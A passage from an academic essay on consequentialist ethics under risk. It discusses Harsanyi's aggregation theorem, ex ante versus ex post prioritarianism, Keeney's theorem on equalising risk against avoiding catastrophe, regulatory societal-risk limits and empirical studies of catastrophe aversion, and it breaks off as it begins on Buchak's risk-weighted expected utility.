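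A consequentialist who takes the second course can count forced treatment as part of the outcome, and stochasticism then allows different verdicts. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson denies that this captures the moral significance of taking a risk, but outcomes can include facts about risk too. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley apply expected utility theory to outcomes that include objective chances. They can distinguish a person who was never in danger from one who was in danger but escaped harm. Including such facts makes the axiom easier to satisfy but less informative, because almost any difference between two actions can then count as a difference between their outcomes.

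### Harsanyi's theorem

The axioms considered so far do not determine how to combine the interests of different people. John Harsanyi proposed an answer in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Unlike his contract argument, his *aggregation theorem* does not use imaginary parties who each have an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi's later judgment that the theorem gives less insight into the nature of morality than the contract argument but has the advantage of "almost trivial" philosophical assumptions.

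In moral terms, the assumptions are as follows:

1. The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. The moral ranking of prospects also satisfies the axioms and uses the same probabilities.
3. The *ex ante Pareto principle* holds: if an option gives every person a better prospect, it is the better option. The theorem also needs the corresponding rule for ties, that if two options are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall.

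From these assumptions, Harsanyi derived that the moral utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the utilities of the *n* people concerned, up to a choice of zero point:

*U*(*o*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>(*o*).

The theorem permits unequal weights, as the forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes. To give everyone the same weight, a utilitarian needs a common scale for comparing different people's utilities and a further assumption of impartiality.

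A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. In one option, a coin toss determines whether both live or both die. In the other, it determines which of them lives. Suppose that each person's utility depends only on whether she herself survives. Each then has a 1 in 2 chance of survival in either option, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the options are equally good. Since the moral ranking also follows expected utility,

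½*U*(both live) + ½*U*(neither lives) = ½*U*(only the first lives) + ½*U*(only the second lives).

If we set the utility of neither person living at zero, the utility of saving both must equal the sum of the utilities of saving each one alone. It can't matter that one option might kill both at once.

Expected utility theory alone allows a consequentialist to treat fifty deaths as more than fifty times as bad as one. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out for anyone who accepts his assumptions and gives each person's survival the same weight. This is a substantial moral conclusion, which suggests that the assumptions are less trivial than Harsanyi thought. The economist Peter Diamond, for example, rejected the second assumption because it does not allow a preference for a fair lottery over simply choosing who will benefit.

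Even if all the assumptions are true, the theorem does not prove that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. The utilities in the sum represent how prospects rank for each person, and they need not be proportional to her welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. If one person has 100 units of welfare and another has none, their utilities add up to 10. If each has 50 units, their utilities add up to about 14.1. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but the equal distribution ranks higher morally. To reach classical utilitarianism, Harsanyi's followers must also argue that utility measures welfare directly.

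The theorem also applies only to a fixed population. It can help us compare two safety rules if the same people will exist under either, but not two policies that would cause different people, or a different number of people, to be born. John Broome and others have extended Harsanyi's approach to such cases, but they need further assumptions.

### A conditional answer

Consequentialists therefore have a principled but conditional answer to the mixture appraisal problem. If Harsanyi's assumptions are true, if everyone counts equally, and if utility measures welfare, the best prospect for a fixed population is the one with the highest expected total welfare. Hansson can accept the proof and reject one of its premises, and so can a consequentialist, because the view that only outcomes and prospects matter does not require the sure-thing principle, continuity or the ex ante Pareto principle.

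The proof is a stronger reply to some of his complaints than to others. The sure-thing principle appeals even to people who have never thought about expected utility, so a regulator who discovers that her attitude to disasters conflicts with it has a reason to reconsider. Stochasticism is less persuasive to someone who believes that a surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses. If the outcomes record only who lives and who dies, that person has already rejected stochasticism, and a theorem that assumes it gives them no new reason to change their mind.

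## Assessing each person's prospects or the final distribution

Harsanyi's sum counts each person's expected utility but not how the danger is spread. A consequentialist who thinks the spread matters can combine people's interests differently while still looking only at outcomes and probabilities.

Such a view is often called "ex ante consequentialism", but the name is ambiguous. It can mean that we should judge an act by its prospect and not by its actual result. Someone who minimises expected deaths already does that, but doing so gives her no guidance about who should bear a risk. The name can also mean that we should first assess how good the prospect is for each person, and then combine these assessments into an overall judgment. The second meaning is the one that bears on Hansson's complaint about distribution.

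Under its rival, ex post assessment, the assessor also decides before the outcome is known, but she values each possible final distribution and then weights these values by their probabilities.

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi with a case in which two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Bradley and Stefánsson make the good a kidney. Suppose Ruth and Tom both need the kidney, and it would be equally good for either to receive it. Tossing a coin still seems better than giving the kidney to Ruth, because the toss gives Tom a chance.

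Expected utility cannot capture this. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal gives each patient a utility of 1 for receiving the kidney and 0 for not receiving it. The total is then 1 whoever receives it, and the coin toss has an expected total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Choosing other utilities would not help, because if the two outcomes are equally good, the average of their values equals the value of either one.

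The case challenges the sure-thing principle. If the coin lands heads, Ruth gets the kidney, as she would if the doctor simply gave it to her. If it lands tails, Tom gets it, which is equally good. The toss does no better than the gift in either event, so according to the principle it is no better overall. The ex ante Pareto principle does not apply, because the toss improves Tom's prospect and worsens Ruth's. Diamond could therefore accept that each patient should follow expected utility in her own life but deny that a fair-minded doctor must follow it when choosing between patients.

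A defender of the sure-thing principle can explain the appeal of the toss in two ways. One is that it prevents favouritism, in which case a doctor whom everyone already knows to be impartial gains nothing by tossing a coin. The other, which John Broome developed, is that the outcomes were never equally good. If Tom loses a fair toss, he goes without a kidney but has had an equal chance of one, which makes the outcome less unfair than if he had never had a chance. The toss is then better than the gift whichever way the coin lands, so the principle recommends it. Broome's reply saves the principle, but only by including in the outcome more than who ends up with what.

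### Equality and priority under risk

Someone who wants to act on Diamond's intuition can be an *ex ante egalitarian* and try to reduce inequality between people's prospects. An *ex post egalitarian* tries to reduce the inequality that will actually result. Adler and Sanchirico's *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006) contrasts equalising expected well-being with equalising actual well-being. The coin toss gives Ruth and Tom equal prospects but leaves them as unequal in the end as an outright gift would.

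*Prioritarians* do not object to inequality as such. They think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. To express this, they apply to each person's well-being a function *f* that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and add up the results. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, sets out the two ways of extending this to risk. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* and *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is person *i*'s well-being in that state, the value of a prospect is

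ex post: Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*))

ex ante: Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*)).

Ex post prioritarians give priority to people who end up badly off, while ex ante prioritarians give priority to people whose expected well-being is low.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives an example in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* of how the two assessments can conflict. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of a medicine and two acutely ill patients, Alice and Belinda, who are on their way to her and equally likely to arrive first. She can give the whole dose to whoever arrives first, or split it between them, which makes it much less effective.

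| Policy | Alice arrives first | Belinda arrives first | Expected well-being of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first patient | Alice 10, Belinda 0 | Alice 0, Belinda 10 | 5 |
| Half a dose each | Alice 4, Belinda 4 | Alice 4, Belinda 4 | 4 |

With the square root as *f*, an ex ante prioritarian values the whole-dose policy at √5 + √5, about 4.47, and the split at √4 + √4 = 4, so she gives the first patient the whole dose. An ex post prioritarian splits the dose, because the whole-dose policy is certain to leave one patient with 10 and the other with nothing, which has a value of √10 + √0, about 3.16.

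### Changing course after the lottery

Suppose Penelope has decided, on ex ante grounds, to give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive, and then learns that Alice is in the foyer. Under this policy, Alice's prospect has risen to 10 and Belinda's has fallen to 0. The ex ante prioritarian formula now gives 3.16 for the whole dose and 4 for the split, so Penelope should split the dose if she follows the formula. The same would be true if Belinda had arrived first. Following the formula at each moment therefore leaves both patients with 4, whereas keeping to the original plan would have given each an expectation of 5.

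Gustafsson proves that such a case exists for every function a prioritarian might choose. Ex ante prioritarians never violate the ex ante Pareto principle in a single choice, but they can violate it over a whole plan. Diamond's case is even more awkward for an ex ante egalitarian who looks only at current prospects. After the coin has awarded the kidney to Ruth, her prospect is 1 and Tom's is 0. A second toss would make their prospects equal again, as would a third toss after that.

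Broome's account of fairness offers one solution. Tom has already had his equal chance, and losing doesn't change that, so he has no claim to another. Another solution is to be *resolute*, which means choosing the plan that was best at the outset and sticking to it. Gustafsson asks what counts as the outset. If it is each agent's own first choice, two agents who both follow the rule can still bring about a result that is worse in prospect for everyone. If it is the beginning of time, many people had no definite expectation of well-being then, since they might never have existed. He adds that a resolute agent departs from consequentialism, because what she should choose no longer depends only on the consequences of her current options. A hospital that has announced a lottery has an ordinary reason to honour the result, but that reason comes from what it told the patients, which a ranking of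 prospects leaves out.

Real people also change course, and *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) studies choice reversals of this kind. One explanation is that people care about fair chances beforehand and fair shares afterwards, so their preferences are inconsistent over time. Another is that they consistently apply a simple rule, such as giving equal treatment to people they cannot tell apart.

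### Rejecting what everyone would prefer

If Penelope is an ex post prioritarian, she has no reason to change her plan when she learns who has arrived, because she would have split the dose from the start. But splitting the dose gives both patients a worse prospect than they could have had, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that she would be right. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first will leave both children with considerably impaired vision (a utility of 0.8). The second will leave one child with excellent vision (1) and the other with severely impaired vision (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine therefore gives each child an expected utility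 of 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about Adam, or only about Bill, would choose it.

Teresa, however, cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which child would be severely impaired, whether Bill or Adam, she would give both the equal medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now, because she already knows what she would decide with full information. Their argument requires only that she follow a preference she would have in every possible state, which is a much weaker requirement than expected utility theory as a whole.

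A defender of the ex ante Pareto principle can answer that, as things stand, neither child is the loser, and a guardian for each would approve of the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this approval counts for little because it rests on ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly but his guardian did not know, she could not justify the riskier medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's approval. The same is true if she could easily have found out but had not bothered. Their argument is hard to reject for anyone who agrees that 0.8 for each child is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. A utilitarian can reject it because she prefers the second distribution, which has a total of 1.65 rather than 1.6.

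The question affects screening policy. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force judged that routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 would do each woman slightly more expected harm than good, and it recommended against them. Routine screening would still have helped some of the women who would otherwise end up worst off, those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should not advise a test that is bad for her in expectation. But they hold that public officials are also responsible for a just distribution of health. Officials might therefore have reason to take money from services that modestly benefit every woman and spend it on more accurate screening, even if this made each woman's prospect slightly worse.

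Ex post prioritarians face a harder case, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009. In Mahtani's version, one option gives two people an even chance of both having 9 units of well-being or both having none, and the other gives each of them 4 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expectation of 4.5. With the square root as *f*, an ex post prioritarian values the gamble at 3 and the safe option at 4, so she refuses the gamble on their behalf. Yet neither person would gain at the other's expense, and they end up equal whatever happens. The argument from full information does not support her here, because Teresa would take the gamble if she knew it would succeed and the safe option if she knew it would fail. Ex post egalitarians, who object only to inequality, can choose by each person's expectation. Prioritarians have to say that well-being matters more at lower levels even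 when only one person's interests are at stake.

A theorem in Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) helps explain why each view has a drawback. Suppose a coin toss will determine which of two sets of options a group faces, and the group can either choose a plan before the toss or wait and choose afterwards. Myerson shows that only a utilitarian rule can ensure both that this timing never affects what people can expect and that the group never chooses something worse for everyone. Penelope's verdict depends on timing if she is an ex ante prioritarian, and she accepts a worse prospect for both patients if she is an ex post one.

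### Whose prospect is it?

The ex ante view also assumes that each person has one prospect. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argued that a person's prospect can depend on how the decision-maker picks her out. Suppose again that the factory's fumes will kill exactly one of a hundred neighbours. Ann, one of the neighbours, has a 1 in 100 chance of dying if the decision-maker picks her out by name. But if she is in fact the victim, she is certain to die when picked out as "the neighbour who will die".

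Penelope's table has the same difficulty. Suppose the receptionist phones to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which. If she gives the first patient the whole dose, Ms Smith will have 10 and Ms Jones will have 0. Compared with splitting the dose, this policy gives Alice and Belinda each a better prospect, but it is worse for Ms Jones, who is one of them. An ex ante prioritarian therefore gives the first patient the whole dose if she assesses the prospects of Alice and Belinda, but splits it if she assesses those of Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Utilitarians avoid this problem because the total is the same under either pair of names, and ex post assessors avoid it because what a patient finally receives does not depend on which name is used for her.

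Mahtani objects to insisting on ordinary names and ignoring contrived descriptions, because anyone can turn a description into a name, for instance by deciding to call the first patient Frank. Penelope might also know far more about Ms Smith than about Alice. If she instead chose the description that captures what is morally relevant about each patient, she would be making a further moral judgment, but the principle was supposed to require only concern for each person's prospects.

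Mahtani prefers to count an option as better for everyone in prospect only if it is better under every way of naming the people concerned. This revised principle no longer implies that Penelope is wrong to split the dose. It still implies that an ex post prioritarian is wrong to refuse the gamble that gives two people either 9 units each or nothing, because the two always end up equally well off, so renaming them doesn't change either one's prospects.

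The repair also makes the principle much weaker. Suppose Martha can have either 4 units for certain or a gamble that gives her 9 if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, while Neil has 15 whatever happens. The gamble seems better for her and no worse for him. But if we use one name for "Neil if the coin lands heads, Martha if it lands tails", the person with that name expects 7.5 from the gamble and 9.5 from the safe option, so the repaired principle does not support choosing the gamble. Luc Bovens objects to this repair in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024). Having to treat Neil as an interested party is certainly a serious drawback.

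### Identified and statistical victims

Societies spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than on safety measures that would prevent one death among people who can't be identified in advance. Hansson notes that this is hard to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same, but an ex ante prioritarian can defend it. Let survival have a value of 1 and death 0, with *f* again the square root. Saving a miner who would certainly have died raises his prospect from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of a thousand people also saves one life on average, but the gain is only 1,000 × (1 − √0.999), or about 0.5. An ex post prioritarian counts the two as equal if the people are otherwise equally well off.

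Hansson explores the distinction with three chemicals, each of which affects a thousand people:

- Chemical A raises the rate of a rare liver cancer from almost zero to 0.5 per cent.
- Chemical B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent.
- Chemical C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent.

A, B and C each cause about five extra cases of disease. Doctors can identify A's victims, because almost nobody else gets the disease it causes. They can tell that B has caused some of the fifteen or so cases of leukaemia, but not which ones. They cannot distinguish the increase from C from chance variation, though Hansson insists that an effect can be serious without being detectable.

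He describes A's victims as identified and B's as statistical, but nobody can pick out A's victims until they fall ill. Before exposure, each person faces the same additional risk of 0.5 percentage points from any of the three chemicals. If the groups are otherwise alike and the cancers equally bad, the final distributions also match, so a regulator has no ex ante or ex post reason to treat A as worse than B or C. The difference may matter later, when A's victims can seek compensation but B's cannot show which of them has a claim. The miner's case is different because the rescuers can already single him out when they decide, even if they know him only as the man tapping on the pipe.

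### Back to the gas leak

An ex ante assessor who cares only about improving the worst individual prospect releases the gas, since the repairman would otherwise face a 0.9 chance of death and the gas exposes each neighbour to a chance of only 0.001. A prioritarian must also count the neighbours. With the square root as *f*, sending the repairman in reduces total value by 1 − √0.1, or about 0.68, while releasing the gas reduces it by 10,000 × (1 − √0.999), or about 5, so she sends him in. In Hansson's milder version, where the alternative is a 0.01 risk to each of a hundred people, spreading the danger reduces total value by only about 0.5, so she spares the one person even though the expected number of deaths rises from 0.9 to 1.

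She could release the gas in the original case too if she gave much more weight to poor prospects. Setting *f*(*p*) at −1/*p*², where *p* is a person's chance of survival, would be enough. But she would then rather raise one person's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 than save each of 24 people from an even chance of death. An ex post prioritarian sends the repairman in under both versions, because each death makes the final distribution worse by the same amount if people are otherwise equally well off.

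Ex ante assessment therefore partly addresses Hansson's concern about distribution, to an extent that depends on how much weight it gives to the people in most danger. Neither ex ante nor ex post assessment addresses his concerns about consent and intention, because a repairman who volunteers is in as much danger as one who is ordered in, and a carelessly thrown brick can be as dangerous as an aimed one.

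## Equal individual risk against avoiding many deaths at once

Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criticizes expected utility for ruling out two attitudes that seem reasonable. A cautious person may prefer a 1 in 1,000 probability of one death to a 1 in 100,000 probability of fifty. A fair-minded person may prefer to expose each of a hundred people to a 0.01 probability of death rather than one person to a probability of 0.9. Hansson presents these as separate faults, and a reader might hope for a rule that corrects both.

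His own example of fairness shows why that is difficult. If the fates of the hundred people are independent, there is a 0.26 chance that two or more will die. If one person bears all the danger, at most one person can die. To spare that person, the fair-minded chooser accepts a substantial chance of the multiple deaths that the cautious chooser wants to avoid.

### Keeney's theorem

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflict is general. Suppose one person has a 0.9 chance of dying, another has a 0.1 chance, and their fates are independent. The probability that both die is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the probability that both survive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that exactly one dies is 0.82. If each person instead has a 0.5 chance of dying, the probability that both die rises to 0.25, but the expected number of deaths is still 1.

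| Individual risks | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

The same thing happens with other figures. Let the risks be *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, with *p*<sub>1</sub> the larger, and move an amount δ from the first person to the second. The probability that both die becomes

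(*p*<sub>1</sub> − δ)(*p*<sub>2</sub> + δ) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + δ(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> − δ).

The added term is positive for any transfer that narrows the gap between the two people without reversing it. In the table δ is 0.4, so the probability of a double death rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This happens because risks of 0.9 and 0.1 make each person's fate, and so the total number of deaths, fairly predictable, whereas risks of 0.5 give each person an even chance of dying.

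*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference, at equal expected deaths, for the option less likely to kill many people at once. A catastrophe-averse planner who cares about nothing else must therefore choose the unequal risks. Keeney drew a further conclusion about planners who prefer the equal ones. Suppose that a planner follows expected utility and that her utility depends only on the number of deaths, so that *v*(0), *v*(1) and *v*(2) are the utilities of no deaths, one death and two. Subtracting the expected utility of the unequal risks from that of the equal risks gives

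0.16 × [*v*(0) + *v*(2) − 2*v*(1)].

She prefers the equal risks only if this is positive. But then she must also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, which makes her risk-seeking about the number of deaths. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that equalising two people's risks has the same effect in a group of any size, provided that everyone's fates are independent of one another before and after the change.

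### When fates are linked

That proviso often fails for the hazards that worry people most, such as hurricanes and terrorist attacks, which threaten everyone in one place at once. Bernard and colleagues therefore extended Keeney's result to correlated risks. If two people each have a 0.5 chance of dying, the probability that both die is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their deaths. They live or die together when ρ = 1, and exactly one of them dies when ρ = −1. The equal risks raise the probability that both die above the original 0.09 only if ρ is greater than −0.64.

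A coin toss can produce a correlation of −0.64 between two workers' deaths. Suppose the workers must fill two posts, one with a 0.9 chance of death and the other with a 0.1 chance. If they toss a coin for the posts, each worker's risk before the toss is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. The toss equalises their risks without changing the danger of either post, so the probabilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths are still 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. Similarly, if the chemical factory had several competent repairmen, they could draw lots, and at most one of them would die. The conflict arises when someone equalises risks by changing what people are exposed to, as the manager does when she releases the gas over the neighbourhood.

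Correlation can also make the conflict worse. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which would reduce the differences in risk between skilled and unskilled drivers. But a software fault might crash every car on the same day, so the system would also make a catastrophe more likely.

With more than two people, it may not be clear which option is more catastrophic. In one of their examples, three people have risks of death of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and no two people's fates are correlated. A change then gives everyone a risk of 0.5, still with no correlation between any two people. The chance that all three die falls from 1 in 8 to zero, but the chance that exactly two die rises from 5 in 16 to 3 in 4, and the number of deaths varies more. The change would therefore appeal to a planner who most fears losing the whole group, but not to one who dislikes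 variation in the number of deaths.

### Fairness and the number of deaths

Keeney's conclusion about risk-seeking also depends on the premise that utility is a function of the number of deaths alone. Broome (1982) objected in *Equity in Risk Bearing* that standard utility functions are incompatible with valuing fairness, so the conclusion does not follow.

The case of the two workers supports the objection. The probabilities of no deaths, one death and two deaths are the same whether the workers toss a coin or the manager assigns the posts, so any function of the number of deaths must rank the two procedures equally. A planner who thinks the toss is fairer cannot express that view with such a function, so we cannot infer her attitude to the number of deaths from a proof about these functions. She may prefer risks of 0.5 and 0.5 to risks of 0.9 and 0.1 because she thinks equal risks are fairer,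 even though she dislikes their higher chance of two deaths.

Broome's objection doesn't change the mathematical result that, if the risks are independent and no lottery is available, equalising them raises the chance of multiple deaths. A planner can consistently care about both equalising risk and avoiding multiple deaths, but she has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Value can depend on more than the number of deaths even when nobody is treated unfairly. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. Each member has a 1 in 4 chance of dying whether they fly together or apart. If they fly apart, exactly one will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that all survive and a 1 in 4 chance that all die. Schelling thought they should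 fly together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, contrast the family with the president and vice-president of the United States, who travel separately so that one crash cannot kill them both. Both policies are sensible because a bereaved family and a leaderless government are different harms. A consequentialist can count each harm as a further consequence of the deaths without giving special weight to large numbers of deaths as such.

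The same is true of a much larger example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He compares a one in a million chance that 200 million people will die with the certainty that 200 people will. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but Sunstein would give priority to the first danger because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. His view is plausible, because a country might not survive such a loss. This supports taking special care over disasters that could destroy a society, but it gives much less support to Hansson's cautious person, who is worried about fifty deaths.

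### Attempts to combine the two aims

Later writers, including Keeney himself, mostly stopped trying to express everything in one function of the death toll. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the number of deaths from the equity of the resulting deaths and the equity of the process that leads to them. Sarin (1985), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, likewise proposed separate measures of ex ante and ex post equity, which a planner can combine with the number of possible deaths to rank options.

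Separate measures show the trade-off but do not determine how to make it. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Fishburn examined six principles of equity for two people exposed to a public hazard and worked out which of these principles a planner can accept together. In *Evaluating life or death prospects* (2012), Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey found that there are more ways to respect both ex ante and ex post aims when each person's only possible outcomes are life and death than when well-being can take any level.

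A catastrophe-averse planner prefers a coin toss that always kills exactly one of two people to one that spares or kills both together. Rheinberger and Treich show that the utilitarian sum and both prioritarian formulas treat the two tosses as equally good. A formula that ranks the first toss higher must make the value of saving one person depend on how many others die in the same event, so the survival of people whom a policy does not affect can change how the formula evaluates that policy. Such a formula also violates the rule for ties in Harsanyi's theorem. A planner may also become catastrophe averse for a different reason, by giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

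Concern for equality in the final result favours the first toss, since the two people end up equal whether they live or die. It therefore conflicts with catastrophe aversion, even though each person faces the same risk in both tosses. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), Fleurbaey proposes a criterion that favours the first toss. For each possible final distribution, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of these levels. Let survival count as 1 and death as 0, and suppose that the planner averages the square roots of people's well-being. When one person lives and the other dies, the average is 0.5, and the equivalent level is its square, 0.25. The toss that always kills one of them is therefore worth 0.25, while the toss that spares or kills both is worth 0.5.

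### Limits on individual and societal risk

Safety regulators in various countries pursue both aims with two kinds of limit. An *individual* limit caps the chance of death that a hazard may impose on any one person. This prevents the most extreme inequalities but permits any inequality below the cap. A *societal* limit restricts how often accidents of a given size may happen.

Regulators usually draw societal limits on a *frequency–number diagram*, which shows how often accidents kill at least *d* people, for each number *d*. The limit is a straight line that slopes downwards on logarithmic scales, and regulators treat a hazard as intolerable if its curve rises above the line. They quote the slope without its minus sign. Suppose a line allows accidents with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years. With a slope of 1, it allows accidents with at least a hundred deaths once in a million years,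 so ten times the deaths require a tenth of the frequency. With a slope of 2, it allows them only once in ten million years. Any slope above 1 expresses catastrophe aversion.

We can place Hansson's cautious person on this scale. A line that just permits a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death rules out a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths only if its slope is above about 1.18. A slope of 2 rules it out easily.

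These lines have a serious defect. Evans and Verlander showed in 1997 that a regulator who follows one is using a version of maximin, because she judges each hazard only by the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Two imaginary plants, judged against the line with a slope of 2, illustrate the problem. Over ten million years, the first plant has an expected 1.1 accidents that kill a hundred people and no others. The second has an expected 0.9 such accidents, plus 90 that kill ten people. The first plant fails because its frequency for a hundred deaths is slightly too high. The second passes at every point, although its expected number of deaths is 990 and the first plant's is 110. Even if the badness of an accident rises with the square of the number killed, the second plant is worse, with a total of 18,000 compared with 11,000 for the first.

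A regulator could avoid this by multiplying the badness of each possible accident by its frequency and setting a limit on the total. Rheinberger and Treich complain that tolerability limits of either kind lack a good theoretical basis. Regulators who use them first discard the policies that fail and then apply cost–benefit analysis to the rest, so the limits work as constraints that no benefit can outweigh. With two such constraints, every option may fail. In the gas leak, an individual limit would forbid sending the repairman in, and a strict societal limit would forbid releasing the gas. Such limits are more useful for deciding whether to build the factory than for responding to a leak.

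### Are people averse to catastrophes?

Rasmussen's team assumed that the public regards a rare disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill the same total number of people. Most later evidence suggests otherwise, at least when researchers ask people to choose directly. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate nineteen results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen indicate *catastrophe acceptance*, a preference for the option with a greater risk of many deaths at once. Three indicate catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

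Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents worse. Given a safety budget to allocate, 23 per cent wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. In a transport study by Carlsson and colleagues, members of the Swedish public also tended to prefer preventing frequent accidents with one death. Swedish public administrators were divided, with roughly 40 per cent on each side and the rest indifferent.

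In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger asked people to choose between safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and the number killed. He assumed that the badness of *d* deaths is *d* raised to some power and estimated the power at 0.84. On that estimate, fifty deaths are about 27 times as bad as one, but Hansson's cautious person needs them to be more than a hundred times as bad.

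The clearest evidence for catastrophe aversion comes from a test of Keeney's own choice. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified member of a group with an independent risk to every member. For a group of a hundred, the independent risk was 1 in 100 each, and 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain death. If the victim was equally likely to be anyone in the group, though, both options gave each person the same risk, so these participants could avoid multiple deaths without sacrificing equality. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the comparison, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risks.

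Keller and Sarin also tested a choice between equal and unequal risks. A hundred islanders, fifty in the north and fifty in the south, are susceptible to a fatal disease. A health officer can give everyone the same small dose of serum, which leaves each with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or double the dose for the northerners, which lowers their risk to 5 per cent but raises the southerners' to 15 per cent. The expected number of deaths is ten either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

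This result is strong evidence that people care about fairness but weak evidence that they accept catastrophes. The standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal doses, so equality barely increases the danger of a large death toll. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. They seem to have chosen the fair option because it was fair, as Broome would expect, and not because they liked risk.

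Answers also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a guaranteed outcome and one with a 1 in 3 chance that everyone survives and a 2 in 3 chance that everyone dies. When they described the guaranteed outcome as 200 people saved, 72 per cent chose it. When they described it as 400 deaths, 22 per cent did. When Druckman later mentioned both the survivors and the deaths, 43 per cent chose it. The majority choice reversed although the facts stayed the same, so it is hard to infer that respondents have a settled attitude to catastrophes.

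The type of hazard matters too. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear power. People paid attention to how many people an accident might kill, not to its probability. Hubert and colleagues found catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators, but these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. Participants in Rheinberger's study said they would hold a planner responsible for a series of small accidents but regarded a rare large one as an act of chance. That is a judgment about blame, and it gives no reason to think the deaths in the large accident matter less.

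All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to what people would think about a disaster on Sunstein's scale. But they undermine the claim that steep limits for ordinary industrial accidents simply reflect public opinion. Hansson's objection does not depend on that claim, because he argues only that a cautious attitude is morally reasonable, and it could be reasonable even if most people did not share it.

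## Risk-weighted consequentialism

A consequentialist who wants to avoid disasters can change the formula that combines values with probabilities, without counting some deaths as worse than others. Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that two people who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is can still reasonably differ about how much to give up in the worse cases to gain more in the better ones. Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a measure of this attitude to risk to the usual utilities and probabilities.

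In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that consequentialism permits risk weighting because it specifies only the ends of moral action, not how to choose the means under uncertainty.

### How the formula works

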